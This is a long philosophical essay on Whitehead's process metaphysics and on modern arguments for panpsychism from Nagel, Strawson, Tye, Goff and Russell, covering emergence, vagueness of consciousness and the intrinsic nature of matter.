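By 1925 Whitehead was calling the mistake he saw behind the bifurcation the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", which means taking an abstraction for the concrete thing. A map of the London Underground leaves out the streets, and this is a problem only if someone concludes that London has no streets. Physicists similarly leave out colour, value and purpose. Whitehead thought their success had persuaded philosophers that nature contains only what physics describes. If so, he wrote, poets who praise the rose for its scent should congratulate themselves instead, because the scent would belong to their minds and not to the rose.

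Physics can be successful without being complete. But it doesn't follow that physicists have left out something that is in the rose, because an abstraction can also leave out things that exist somewhere else.

His main example of the fallacy was simple location, the idea that a bit of matter is just where it is and that we can describe it fully without mentioning any other place or time. Whitehead thought Newton's physics conflicted with this idea. If bodies have only mass, shape and motion, gravity is an extra fact that nothing about them explains. He also argued, in an earlier lecture of *Modes of Thought*, that velocity makes no sense if instants are self-contained.

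Suppose a ball has rolled *t*² metres after *t* seconds. After one second it is one metre from the start. That fact alone fits any speed, because a ball could be passing this point quickly, slowly or not at all. To find the speed, we have to look at neighbouring times:

- Between 1 second and 1 + *h* seconds, the ball rolls (1 + *h*)² − 1 = 2*h* + *h*² metres.
- Its average speed over that interval is therefore 2 + *h* metres per second.
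- As *h* shrinks towards zero, the average approaches 2 metres per second.

Mathematicians define the velocity at one second as this limit, so velocity at an instant has an exact meaning. Whitehead knew this reply and thought it supported him. Position is a value at one time, but the limit depends on positions at other times, and a world of self-contained instants gives us no reason to consider those.

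Whitehead overstated his case when he called this a "fatal contradiction" in Newton's picture of the world. A Newtonian can say that velocity is a fact about the ball's path and not about the ball at a single instant. A contradiction arises only if she adds that positions at an instant are the whole of reality, and she can avoid it by dropping that claim or by counting velocity as a further basic property that a body has at each instant. But he was right that positions at one instant do not settle what happens next. A ball at rest and a ball rolling through the same point have the same position, but a second later they are in different places. This supports the similar arguments of Leibniz and Bergson, but like theirs it gives no reason to think that the ball experiences anything.

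### The electromagnetic field as a model

Whitehead took his alternative to simple location from electromagnetism. He had written his Cambridge fellowship dissertation on James Clerk Maxwell's theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead*. In this theory, apparently empty space is full of activity, and the field at any point depends on the history of charges everywhere. Whitehead liked Michael Faraday's remark that an electric charge is, in a sense, everywhere. He also pointed out that "half a wave tells only half the story". He concluded that a thing's surroundings are part of what it is, and he used the same pattern in his own theory of gravity and model of the atom.

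Electromagnetism doesn't quite establish this. A physicist can state the strength and direction of the field at a point without mentioning the charges that produced it. A believer in simple location can accept that distant things affect what happens here after a delay, which is what the theory shows. Whitehead went further and held that past events are present in later ones. His evidence came from experience, where an earlier feeling can be part of what someone feels now.

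### The terms of *Process and Reality*

Whitehead set out his system in *Process and Reality* (1929). He called the basic units of the world actual occasions, and described them as "drops of experience, complex and interdependent". Each is a brief event that forms itself out of its past and then ends. Whitehead had thought that events flow into one another without a break, but he changed his mind in 1925, mainly because we experience time as irreversible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. William James had already said that human experience grows in drops. In *An Introduction to Whitehead's Philosophy*, the theologian John Cobb notes that Whitehead suggested four to ten of these drops a second.

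A prehension is the way an occasion takes account of something. It involves the occasion itself, the thing it prehends, and what Whitehead called the subjective form, which is how the occasion feels that thing. For example, two people can hear the same dog bark, one with fear and the other with affection. In a physical prehension, an occasion takes account of earlier occasions. In a conceptual prehension, it takes account of an eternal object, which is a quality or pattern considered purely as a possibility, such as redness, roundness or courage. Thirst involves both, because a thirsty person feels a dry throat and the possibility of quenching the thirst. Eternal objects resemble Plato's Forms, but Whitehead denied that they have a superior existence of their own.

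Each occasion combines many prehensions into a single experience. Whitehead called this process concrescence, from the Latin for growing together. He thought a subjective aim, usually unconscious, guides it towards one way of combining what the occasion has received. The process ends in the occasion's satisfaction, a single, fully definite feeling, and then the occasion perishes. It no longer feels anything, but it remains a fact that later occasions must take into account. Whitehead summed up the process as "The many become one, and are increased by one."

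Surprisingly, nothing basic ever changes in Whitehead's account. An occasion comes to be and perishes, but it never has one property and later another. Change is a difference between one occasion and the next. Whitehead says that "no thinker thinks twice" because he takes even a person to be a long series of occasions.

### One moment of hearing a note

Suppose a violinist plays the A above middle C, which makes the air vibrate 440 times a second. If a listener has four to ten occasions a second, each lasts as long as 44 to 110 vibrations. Cobb analyses the experience of someone who looks at a green tie and wishes it were brown. The philosopher Victor Lowe, who studied with Whitehead, describes the stages more generally in *Whitehead's Metaphysical System* (1951). Applied to one moment of the violin note, their accounts run roughly like this:

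1. The occasion begins by physically prehending its past. This includes events in the listener's brain, which followed events in the ear, the air and the string. It also includes the listener's experience a fraction of a second earlier, and the new occasion starts by sharing the pleasure that was in it.
2. Conceptual prehensions arise from the physical ones. The occasion feels the pitch as a possibility, something a flute could also produce, and values it as welcome or unwelcome.
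3. The subjective aim guides how all this comes together. The tune was about to end, so the occasion tends towards hearing the A as its last note. A cough in the next row contributes very little.
4. Thousands of events in nerve cells fuse into one tone, which the listener hears as coming from the violin. If the listener was expecting an A flat, the occasion also contrasts the note that sounds with the note that might have sounded.
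5. The occasion reaches its satisfaction, which is the hearing of this note with this degree of pleasure or surprise.
6. The occasion perishes, and the next one prehends it. That is why the listener hears one sustained note and not a string of separate ones.

These stages don't follow one another in clock time. Lowe explains that each concrescence is an indivisible act, although we can divide the finished result. Perhaps the later stages depend on the earlier ones as the last line of a proof depends on the first. Nobody can check this by paying attention to a note, because occasions pass too quickly for us to examine one by itself. The stages are a theory of what must happen for us to have the experiences we do.

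The fourth stage also brings back part of the problem Whitehead started with. In 1920 he rejected the idea that the mind adds greenness to the grass. Cobb writes that brain cells can hardly enjoy green as we see it, but must contribute some quality like it, which the person's own occasion transforms into the green of the tie. The gap is smaller than the one Galileo left, because on this theory the cells already feel something. But someone still has to explain how a faint feeling in a cell turns into green or the sound of a violin.

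An occasion is open to its whole past when it begins, unlike Leibniz's windowless monads. In *Whitehead's Philosophy and Some General Notions of Physics and Biology*, Griffin says that once the occasion has taken in these influences, it closes to further ones and settles for itself how to respond. He thinks this leaves a distinct place for both ordinary causes, which work between one occasion and the next, and purposes, which work within a single occasion.

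### An electron as a series of occasions

Whitehead used the word "society" for a group of occasions that share a form because they inherit it from one another. An electron is the simplest kind, a single line of occasions. Each one prehends the one before and repeats its pattern. No underlying stuff lasts from one to the next. Cobb compares this to a film, in which a succession of still pictures looks like one moving object. On this account, an electron moves when later members of the series occur in different places from earlier ones. Each member also prehends other occasions around it, which is how other things affect the electron.

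An electron's conceptual prehensions make almost no difference. It values what it receives but keeps repeating the same pattern. Whitehead also wrote that "the energetic activity considered in physics is the emotional intensity entertained in life". He thought that when physicists describe a transfer of energy, they are describing a transfer of feeling as seen from outside.

This connection is hard to make precise. An electron at rest in a moving train has no kinetic energy relative to a passenger, but it has some relative to a person on the platform. It would be strange if the intensity of the electron's feeling also depended on the observer. Whitehead could answer that measured energy is only an abstraction from the feeling, but he gave no rule for calculating one from the other. He also did not say how long an electron's occasions last, as Lowe points out, so experiments have little to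 test.

### Feeling the past: the answer to Hume

David Hume had argued that our senses show us one event after another but never anything that connects them. We see one billiard ball touch another and the second roll away. We expect the same thing next time out of habit, not because we have seen a power pass between the balls. Whitehead agreed that this was true of sight but thought Hume was wrong to treat sight as the model for all perception.

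Whitehead distinguished two ways of perceiving. In presentational immediacy, we perceive a sharp display of colours, sounds and shapes around us. In causal efficacy, we feel, much more vaguely, the influence of our bodies and of the immediate past. For example, he said, we know that we see with our eyes, and healthy organs put us in a good mood without our noticing them one by one. Our state of mind a quarter of a second ago also carries on into the present one, and we feel it as our own. He thought causal efficacy was more basic and that simple organisms have it too. A jellyfish advances and withdraws as if it felt the influence of its surroundings, though it has nothing like our view of them.

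Whitehead also said that physical prehension and causal influence are the same thing. If you are still angry about something that happened a moment ago, your earlier anger is a cause of your present state and also part of what you now feel. He thought this was the only way to understand causes, because if two events were completely separate, nothing about one could explain anything about the other.

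Whitehead gives the idea of causation a plausible source in experience, where Hume had said there was none to find. A follower of Hume can still ask how we know that these feelings detect real influences. Someone who has lost an arm may feel pain that seems to come from the missing hand. Whitehead could reply that nerves elsewhere are causing the pain, and that causal efficacy always gives us only a vague sense of where influences come from. But then we need physiology to identify the cause, and we learn little from the feeling itself. Because he thought a single account should cover all of nature, Whitehead took the further step of saying that one billiard ball affects another in the way that one moment of anger affects the next.

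### Why consciousness comes late

For Whitehead, an occasion is conscious only when it contrasts what is the case with what might have been. The listener who expects an A flat and hears an A makes such a contrast. Whitehead's favourite example was perceiving that a stone is not grey. We may see a grey stone as grey while hardly noticing it, but to see that a stone is not grey, we have to compare it with the possibility that it is. This takes a lot of integration, so consciousness appears late within an occasion, and only in complicated creatures.

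Much of our own experience is therefore unconscious too. Lowe's example is the slight annoyance readers feel when they turn a page and find another solid mass of print. Whitehead added that what we are most clearly conscious of is usually not what is most basic, because we are conscious only of what the occasion has already simplified. He therefore thought some philosophers had been wrong to start from clear and distinct ideas.

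Pain is a difficulty for this theory, because a severe headache seems conscious whether or not the sufferer compares it with anything. Whitehead could reply that pain includes a wish for it to stop, and so a contrast with another possibility. But he also held that every experience, even an electron's, includes an appetite for or against its own continuation, so the wish alone can't be what makes the headache conscious.

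### Stones and animals

Societies can contain other societies, and Whitehead used this to explain why a stone differs from an animal. A stone contains a vast number of occasions, but none of them brings together what the others feel and acts for the stone as a whole. Any small novelties among its molecules make no detectable difference. Whitehead described a plant as an organised republic of cells, and thought that an animal's society of cells has a central direction.

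An animal's centre is a series of especially complex occasions somewhere in the brain. They receive what the body delivers and send something new back. This series resembles the dominant monad that Leibniz gave each organism, except that it and the cells really influence each other. Whether it explains how one mind can arise among so many cells is a separate problem. Whitehead agrees with Leibniz that stones are mere aggregates.

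### The argument from continuity

Whitehead extended experience so far mainly because nature seems to have no sharp breaks. In *Modes of Thought* he sorted natural occurrences roughly into human life, other animals, plants, single cells, large inorganic things and events on the smallest scale. He thought these kinds shade into one another. Our bodies have no exact edge, since they gain and lose molecules all the time. Cobb adds that human minds evolved from simpler forms, which evolved from still simpler ones.

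Whitehead argued that if human experience is part of nature, it must share some features with the rest of nature. If it shares none, we should admit that we are dualists. He thought we should look for the shared features in our own experience, since it is the part of nature we know most intimately. We have to set aside whatever is special to us, such as thought, eyesight and consciousness. The experience that remains receives influences from the past, with some emotional response and some aim.

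Continuity alone doesn't justify Whitehead's conclusion. Birds descend from animals that could not fly, probably through many stages of leaping and gliding, but we don't conclude that worms have a slight ability to fly. Whitehead himself believed that sight and consciousness began at some point. A physicalist can say the same about experience, so Whitehead needs a reason to treat it differently. Generalising from a single case is also risky. A person who has been inside only one house, and found a piano there, has learned very little about what is in the others. The argument does challenge anyone who accepts evolution but thinks that experience appeared all at once, with no simpler forerunner.

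### Is "feeling" an empty word?

Whitehead uses "feeling" in a technical sense that can apply to an electron even if it has no senses, thoughts or consciousness. A feeling is a positive prehension, which means that an occasion includes something in its own make-up. Lowe warns readers not to read too much into the word "feeling".

Griffin gives a fuller defence of the claim that electrons have experience. He argues that philosophers find it absurd because they assume that conscious sense perception is the basic kind of experience, and it would be silly to say that electrons see. If Whitehead is right about us, our own seeing grows out of something simpler, in which we take over an emotional tone from the past and respond to it. We have this simpler experience unconsciously, so we know roughly what we are ascribing to the electron. Griffin makes a similar point about self-determination, an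 occasion's power to settle for itself how it responds. In an electron it is negligible but not zero. He thinks the difference between negligible and zero is one of kind, because if electrons have any self-determination at all, we can use the same concepts for them and for people.

I think this answers the charge that the word "feeling" is meaningless, provided it still means experience. If it means only that an event takes account of earlier events, a physicalist can agree that electrons have feelings, since only the vocabulary has changed. Griffin clearly means more than this, but his examples from human life don't prove the stronger claim. A physicalist can say that the reader's unnoticed annoyance was a brain process that the reader didn't feel until they noticed it.

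Griffin also makes the claim hard to test. He says that physicists can ignore the electron's self-determination for many purposes without serious distortion, so an electron with feelings would behave almost exactly like one without. The claim is still meaningful, but its support has to come from something other than the behavior of electrons, such as an argument that experience could not have arisen in a world that had none.

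### What God does in the system

In Whitehead's system, God is an actual entity who did not create the world from nothing and cannot control it. Whitehead held that only actual things can be reasons for anything. Eternal objects are not actual, so those that nothing in the world has yet realised must depend on something actual. That is God, who contemplates all eternal objects. God also gives each new occasion its initial aim, a sense of the best that it could make of its situation, and the occasion then completes itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further role, in which God feels every occasion as it ends and preserves what is worth saving. Whitehead thought that nothing like a proof of this role was possible.

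Lowe considers how an atheist might change the system by saying that an occasion gets all its possibilities from its past. Whitehead would answer that nothing new could then appear, and he was not willing to say that novelty simply happens. This answer isn't decisive, because old elements can combine into something new, as letters do in a new sentence, and chance might determine how an occasion combines them. Whitehead's own account also limits novelty. He said that there are no new eternal objects, so everything that will ever happen already exists as a possibility. Bergson would have thought that this gave time too small a role.

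Much of Whitehead's system works without God. Occasions would still prehend their past, societies would still last by repeating a form, and his answers to Hume and to the bifurcation of nature would be unaffected. An atheist would have more trouble with purpose. If each occasion creates itself by pursuing an aim, the aim has to come from somewhere before the occasion can begin. She could say that the occasion inherits a tendency from earlier ones, which might be enough for an electron that only repeats itself. But when a person has a new idea, the atheist would have to accept either that the aim arises partly by chance or that it has no explanation.

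## Can experience arise from matter that has none?

Whitehead took experience to be basic, so he never had to explain how it began. Physicalists hold that there was once no experience anywhere and that it appeared when some bodies became complicated enough. Many panpsychists today think that nobody could make sense of this. Their best-known argument draws little on the older systems and starts from the ordinary facts that we have experiences and that we are made of the same matter as everything else.

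### Nagel's four premises

In the essay *Panpsychism* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued from four premises:

1. **Material composition:** a living organism consists of matter and nothing else.
2. **Non-reductionism:** its mental states, such as pain, are not physical properties, and its physical properties alone do not imply them.
3. **Realism:** these mental states are still real properties of the organism.
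4. **Non-emergence:** apart from its relations to other things, every property of a complex thing derives from its parts and how they affect one another in combination.

He concluded that the parts must have non-physical properties that imply mental states when they combine in the right way. This applies to all matter, because any matter could end up in an organism. If someone brought soil from another galaxy and grew grass in it, a cow could eat the grass, a pregnant woman could drink the milk, and some of that soil would become part of her child's brain.

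Nagel argued for non-reductionism on the grounds that physical descriptions are objective. Creatures quite unlike us could understand everything about the nerve cells in a human brain, but only a being like us could fully understand what our pain feels like. He thought no physical description could imply a description of what an experience feels like.

His principle of non-emergence ruled out what philosophers now call radical emergence, in which a whole has a property that nobody could understand, even in principle, from the properties of its parts. He thought real causes make their effects happen. Given what heat and water are, for example, water at normal pressure has to boil if it gets hot enough. If pain merely followed brain activity, without the activity making it happen, he thought the pain would have no causal explanation.

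Nagel added panpsychism to a list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem. He was most doubtful about realism, because when a mouse is frightened it did not seem to him "that a small material object is frightened". But he could not think of anything else the fear might belong to.

Nagel was also unsure whether to call the hidden properties mental. Physicists postulate properties to explain physical events, so he thought they would never arrive at properties that imply experience. Someone who reasoned from both physical and mental events might find properties that explain both but are themselves neither physical nor mental. Nagel was willing to call this panpsychism too, but most philosophers now call it panprotopsychism, the view that basic matter has features that are not experiences but would, in the right combination, intelligibly yield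 experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knew these features of your brain could in principle work out what it is like to be you.

Double (1983), in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical*, objected that properties underlying both the mental and the physical might well be physical. Nagel had ruled this out by counting a property as physical only if physicists could infer it from physical evidence alone, so the two disagreed partly about what "physical" means.

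### Strawson on liquidity

In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) drew the stronger conclusion that some basic constituents of matter have experience. He allows that wholes often have properties their parts lack. Eleven things that are not cricket teams can make up a cricket team, and a glass of water is liquid although no single water molecule is. We understand how this happens. In Searle's example of wetness, liquidity is just the molecules sliding past one another, and we can explain it using only ideas such as shape, size, charge and motion.

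Strawson thinks all emergence must be like this. If one thing emerges from another, something about the second must account for the first, even if only God could understand what. But facts about size, charge and motion seem to lead only to more facts of the same sort. So if a brain's parts had no experience, nothing about them could account for the brain's experience. This argument shows at most that some kinds of particle have experience, perhaps only those with electric charge. Strawson extends the conclusion to all particles because he would "bet a lot" against such a deep division in nature.

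Bruentrup (2026), in *Emergent Panpsychism*, supports the argument with an imaginary world that contains only abstract objects, such as numbers. No arrangement of numbers could produce a stone. He thinks new physical things can arise from physical things, but that mental things can no more arise from purely physical ones than stones can from numbers.

A physicalist will say that brains and feelings are more like molecules and liquids, and Strawson admits that he relies here on an "unargued intuition". He tries to strengthen it by comparing experience with size, since he finds it absurd that things with no size could make up something that has size. But mathematicians treat a line one metre long as a set of points of zero length, without contradiction. Strawson replies that no real thing could exist at a point, because there would be no room for it. Even if he is right, the comparison is hardly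 more certain than the claim it was meant to support.

Strawson also tries to exclude panprotopsychism. He argues that if "proto-experiential" particles already have some strange experience, panpsychism is true, and if they have none but are just what experience requires, the gap remains. But that assumes that nothing without experience could be what experience requires, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a future theorist might describe basic matter in neutral terms that make its connection to experience clear, or that the connection might be intelligible but beyond human understanding. Strawson does not exclude either possibility, so his argument, like Nagel's, supports either panpsychism or panprotopsychism. Panpsychists may also be unable to explain our experience any more intelligibly, since they have to explain how tiny experiences give rise to ours.

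### The line of descent

In 1874, the English mathematician William Clifford had argued for a similar conclusion from evolution. Our ancestors form an unbroken series back to the simplest organisms, each generation differing slightly from the one before. Clifford thought nobody could say where in this series something as new as consciousness came in, and concluded that even an amoeba has something of the same nature.

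William James set out the reasoning in 1890, in a passage that Strawson quotes, and then attacked the theory of mental atoms to which it had led. James thought it didn't help to say that consciousness was very faint at first. He compared this to a girl in a novel who excused her illegitimate baby by saying that it was very small. If evolution is to be continuous, he wrote, consciousness must have been "present at the very origin of things".

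This argument has the same weakness as Whitehead's argument from continuity, since flight also developed gradually in animals whose ancestors could not fly. There is no right answer as to whether some of the intermediate limbs were wings. Experience could have begun in the same way, if it can have borderline cases.

Many philosophers doubt that there can be. However dim a light is, it is either on or off, to use the comparison in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. This gives the evolutionary argument its modern form:

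1. There are no borderline cases of consciousness. A creature either feels something or feels nothing.
2. The physical features that might produce consciousness, such as a certain amount of information processing, come in degrees.
3. So if consciousness arose from matter without it, some tiny physical change must have switched it on.
4. Any such point would be arbitrary.
5. So consciousness was never switched on, and basic matter already had it.

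One proposal links consciousness to brain cells that fire in rhythm about 40 times a second. In their review *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Mendelovici and Bourget imagine an exact version that requires a rhythm between 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 cycles a second. Under this version, an animal whose brain rhythm was a hundred-millionth of a cycle per second below that range would feel nothing.

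### Tye's change of view

Michael Tye, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, used to be one of the best-known physicalists about consciousness. He held that an experience is a state that represents something and is available to guide action, and he accepted that such states have borderline cases. He changed his mind in his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. Schwitzgebel had just drafted a paper in favour of borderline consciousness, and in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) he was surprised to find that Tye now rejected his own earlier example of it, a tone fading into silence. Tye now held that we can hear silence, so the listener is definitely conscious throughout. Similarly, he held that feeling groggy on waking is a definite experience of something indistinct.

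Tye now thinks that consciousness has two elements. One is representation, which has borderline cases. The other is a basic property that is either present or absent, and he thinks quarks have it. A quark is still not conscious in the ordinary sense, because it represents nothing. When particles form a state that represents something and can guide action, the basic property passes to that state. It never passes from a rock's particles to the rock. Tye compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant as a whole even if all its acts are.

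This probably does not solve his problem. A state can be more or less ready to guide action, as both reviews of the book point out, so there must still be some arbitrary point at which the property passes to the whole. Tye replies that a sharp property can play a vague role. That may be true, but it does not explain which of two almost identical brain states receives the property or why the other does not. His view still requires a sharp beginning for minds like ours, though not for the basic property.

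### One state, two ways of thinking

Many physicalists accept that nobody could deduce a pain from a description of the brain, but they think the gap is only in our ways of thinking. On this account, which philosophers call the phenomenal concept strategy, we have two concepts of the same brain state, one from neuroscience and one from being in the state ourselves. We cannot reason from either concept to the other, so the two seem to stand for different things.

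The philosopher James Tartaglia notes that Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin based their version on a 1974 footnote by Nagel. To imagine brain activity, we picture something we might see. To imagine a pain, we put ourselves into a state that resembles one. Because these kinds of imagining work independently, we can always picture the brain activity and leave out the pain. We could do this even if the activity were the pain, so our ability to do it is poor evidence that they are different. McLaughlin therefore answers Nagel that the right brain activity does make pain happen, since it is the pain, and that no extra property of matter is necessary.

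Philip Goff challenges physicalists with a different example in an exchange that Veit (2026) published this December in *My Debate With Philip Goff*. Goff argues that a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red. A physicalist can agree and say that the neuroscientist lacks a way of thinking about a fact she already knows. Similarly, someone with a map showing every street in a city may not know which street she is on.

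The comparison is imperfect, because the person with the map only needs to find out where she is, whereas the neuroscientist seems to be missing something about red itself. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* describes a version of the strategy on which our concept of an experience refers to it but tells us nothing about it. That is hard to believe of a toothache, since anyone who has one seems to know at least that it hurts.

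Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, asks physicalists to explain how phenomenal concepts arise. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human that lacks these concepts, then they are as hard to explain physically as experience is. If we cannot, then a zombie, a physical duplicate without experience, would have them too. But a zombie would not know what pain is like, so the concepts would not explain how we know it. A physicalist can reply that this argument again relies on what we can conceive, which the phenomenal concept strategy gives us reason to distrust. Nagel later moved closer to this reply. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, he wrote that the link between brain and mind only appears contingent, though he still denied that a purely physical analysis could explain it.

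### Half-conscious creatures

Other physicalists accept that consciousness has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel suggests they may occur between sleep and waking, and in animals somewhere between bacteria and humans. He points out that our failure to imagine such cases may reflect a limit of our imagination.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why we might fail to imagine a borderline experience. To imagine one from the inside, we would have to put ourselves in a state resembling it, and that state would also be only borderline conscious. We can easily imagine a borderline conscious creature from the outside, but then we see nothing that looks like half an experience. People once thought life was all or nothing too, but they now accept viruses as a borderline case.

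A physicalist could instead accept the exact frequency limits in Mendelovici and Bourget's example, but she would then have to say that a minute physical difference is also the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing. They consider this a real problem, because the two differences seem so unequal in size. Accepting borderline cases is a smaller problem, and the only evidence against them is that we find them hard to imagine. The argument from vagueness is therefore weaker than Nagel's.

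### Laws without a reason

Someone could also say that certain kinds of brain activity produce certain experiences by a basic law of nature that has no further explanation. This gives up physicalism as most philosophers understand it, because the physical facts would not determine the experiences without the extra law. But it avoids attributing experience to particles.

Strawson objects that emergence without a reason would be a miracle every time it happened, and that a miracle breaks a law of nature. But an experience that occurred in accordance with a law would not break it. Strawson also grants that the basic properties of particles may have no explanation. Blaesi (2021) notes in *The moral parody argument against panpsychism* that we do not normally expect a causal law to have a cause of its own, and a defender of laws by which experience emerges can say the same.

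The more serious objection is that such laws would be unlike any others we know. The law that governs electric charge has applied to single particles for as long as they have existed. A basic law about toothache would apply only to enormous arrangements of cells, so for billions of years it would have applied to nothing. Nagel made this objection in 2012, when he preferred panpsychism or some other monism to laws that begin to operate "only late in the game" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*). But some panpsychists also need special laws, to connect the experiences of particles with ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* asks why those laws should not start from matter without experience instead.

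### Moral particles

Torturing someone for fun is wrong, but it seems hard to deduce this from facts about particles. If the wrongness is real and cannot emerge from nothing, Nagel's reasoning seems to imply that particles have moral properties, or something close to them. Blaesi calls this view "panmoralism", finds it absurd, and concludes that something is wrong with the parallel argument for panpsychism.

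In *Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism*, Unwin draws the same parallel and blames the premise of realism. Some philosophers think that calling an action wrong expresses an attitude rather than describing a property of the action. Unwin suggests that judging a pigeon to be in pain similarly expresses empathy, so we have no reason to look for the ingredients of pain in the pigeon's atoms. He accepts that animals would still be conscious if nobody judged that they were. But his account is hard to believe when applied to one's own toothache, which hurts whatever attitude anyone takes to it.

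This is also the panpsychist's best answer to Blaesi. We can seriously doubt that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, but not that we feel pain. The parody has more force against people who are equally sure of both. The parody does show that when we can't deduce something from physics, that is not always a good reason to look for it in particles.

### What would settle it

The dispute depends on what "imply" means in Nagel's non-reductionism premise. If it means that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce the experience, defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy accept non-reductionism but deny that every property of a whole must be deducible from its parts. If it means that the physical facts guarantee the experience, they accept non-emergence but reject non-reductionism, because they think the physical facts do guarantee it. Nagel needs the same meaning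 in both premises, so he has to show that where we cannot deduce an experience, nothing physical guarantees it.

Panpsychists would have to give way if a blind neuroscientist could work out what red looks like from a theory of the brain, as a chemist can work out that water flows. Scientists can predict which mixtures of light people will see as the same colour, but these predictions cover only which experiences match, not what they are like. Physicalists would have to take panpsychism much more seriously if someone could deduce the taste of coffee from simpler experiences in the drinker's brain, but nobody has done that either.

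Experiments could help more with the question of borderline cases. If people waking from an anaesthetic always regained consciousness when the pattern of their brain activity changed abruptly, as water freezes at a definite temperature, a sudden start to consciousness would seem much less arbitrary.

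## Does physics describe what matter is, or only what it does?

Nagel and Strawson started from human experience and asked what matter must be like to produce it. Another argument for panpsychism starts from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the intrinsic nature argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes matter only by its structure and by what it does.
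2. Whatever has this structure and does these things must also be something in itself, apart from its relations to other things. This is its intrinsic nature.
3. We know the intrinsic nature of one piece of matter, our own brain, because we know it from the inside, and it involves experience.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that the intrinsic nature of all other matter involves experience too.

The argument starts well and gets weaker as it goes on.

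### What physicists can say about an electron

Physicists describe an electron by a short list of properties:

| Property | Value | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms | How much the electron resists acceleration, and how strongly it gravitates |
| Charge | −1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs | How strongly it repels other electrons and attracts protons |
| Spin | ½ | A measurement along any direction gives one of two results, which is why suitably shaped magnets split a beam of silver atoms in two |

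These figures allow very accurate predictions. In an electric field of one volt per metre, the force on the electron is its charge times the field, or 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ newtons. Dividing this by the mass gives an acceleration of about 1.76 × 10¹¹ metres per second per second. But physics describes charge as what makes things accelerate in an electric field, an electric field as what exerts a force on charges, and mass as resistance to force. Chalmers, quoted in Stubenberg's *Notes to Neutral Monism* (2016), says that physics gives us "the mass role" but not the property that plays it.

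In a comment under *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019) on his blog, Conscience and Consciousness, Goff wrote that there are only mass, charge and the other properties physicists name, and that "those properties are forms of consciousness". He therefore doesn't add experience to the list as a fourth property, as a panpsychist might be expected to.

Shape seems consistent with the claim that physics describes only structure and behaviour, even though a ball is round whatever else exists. Leibniz would have said that roundness is only a matter of how far apart the ball's parts are. It belongs to the ball itself, but it consists of relations among smaller things. Electrons pose even less of a problem for the claim, because no experiment has found any parts or size in them.

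A critic can also say that "mass" might refer to the hidden property, whatever it is. That is possible, but we can refer to something without knowing what it is like, just as I can refer to "the person who took my coat" without being able to recognise them.

### From Leibniz to Goff

Leibniz used the argument against Descartes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains, he thought that a body's extension comes down to relations among its parts, whose own extension comes down to relations among theirs. He held that nothing real could consist of such relations all the way down. Immanuel Kant agreed that we find only relations in matter, but thought we could know almost nothing about what underlies them. Arthur Schopenhauer disagreed with Kant, arguing that each of us knows one thing from the inside, our own will. He concluded that will is the inner nature of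 everything.

Russell (1927), in *The analysis of matter*, explained the problem with an example from arithmetic. Giuseppe Peano had shown that arithmetic follows from five axioms containing three undefined terms. Russell pointed out that the axioms are true of any endless series with a first member, not only of numbers. In an endless row of houses, "zero" could mean the first house and "successor" the next house along. Two plus two would still be four, because if you start two doors along and go two doors further, you end up four doors along. Someone who knew only the axioms could not tell whether they were about numbers or houses.

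Russell likewise thought that the equations of physics leave open what their subject is and reveal "only certain mathematical characteristics" of it. Because all our evidence for physics consists of perceptions, he wanted an account of matter that had room for them. He proposed that electrons are built up out of events, and that "matter is less material, and mind less mental" than people suppose. Feser (2022) notes that Russell was not a panpsychist.

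The English astronomer Arthur Eddington came close to panpsychism. In *The nature of the physical world*, Eddington (1928) discussed a physics problem about an elephant that slides down a hill. The calculation replaces the elephant's bulk with a reading on a weighing machine and the hill with other measurements, so what slides down is "a bundle of pointer readings". Eddington thought something must lie behind the readings, and that in the case of his own brain he knew it was consciousness. He called it "silly" to assume that everything else has a nature at odds with mind and then to wonder where mind comes from. He thought the nature of the rest of the world was continuous with what he found in himself, though he did not think the rest of the world was conscious in the way he was.

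Philosophers then largely forgot the idea. Grover Maxwell revived it in 1978 and Michael Lockwood in 1989, Strawson took it up in 2003, quoting Eddington, and Goff has brought it to a wide public. In Conscience and Consciousness' *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), Goff says that Russell and Eddington did for the science of consciousness what Darwin did for the science of life. The comparison is too generous, because Darwin could explain specific facts, such as why remote islands have bats but no frogs, and nobody has yet used Russell's idea to explain a fact such as why coffee tastes as it does.

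### Does anything have to play the roles?

Some philosophers think that an electron is nothing more than what it does. Sean Carroll takes this view in *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, a 2019 conversation with Goff, where he says that once you have described what all the physical stuff in the universe does, there is nothing else to say.

Goff and others reply with a regress argument. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as flammable things tend to burn. To know what flammability is, you have to know what burning is. If burning is also just a collection of dispositions (to glow, give off heat and leave ash), you have to know what those lead to, and so on. Conscious Entities' *Intrinsic natures* (2017), a sceptical account of Goff's argument, describes the regress as an endless circle. Russell had warned that if we turn everything into laws about other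 things, "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing". He was alluding to a village where everyone makes a living by washing the neighbours' clothes.

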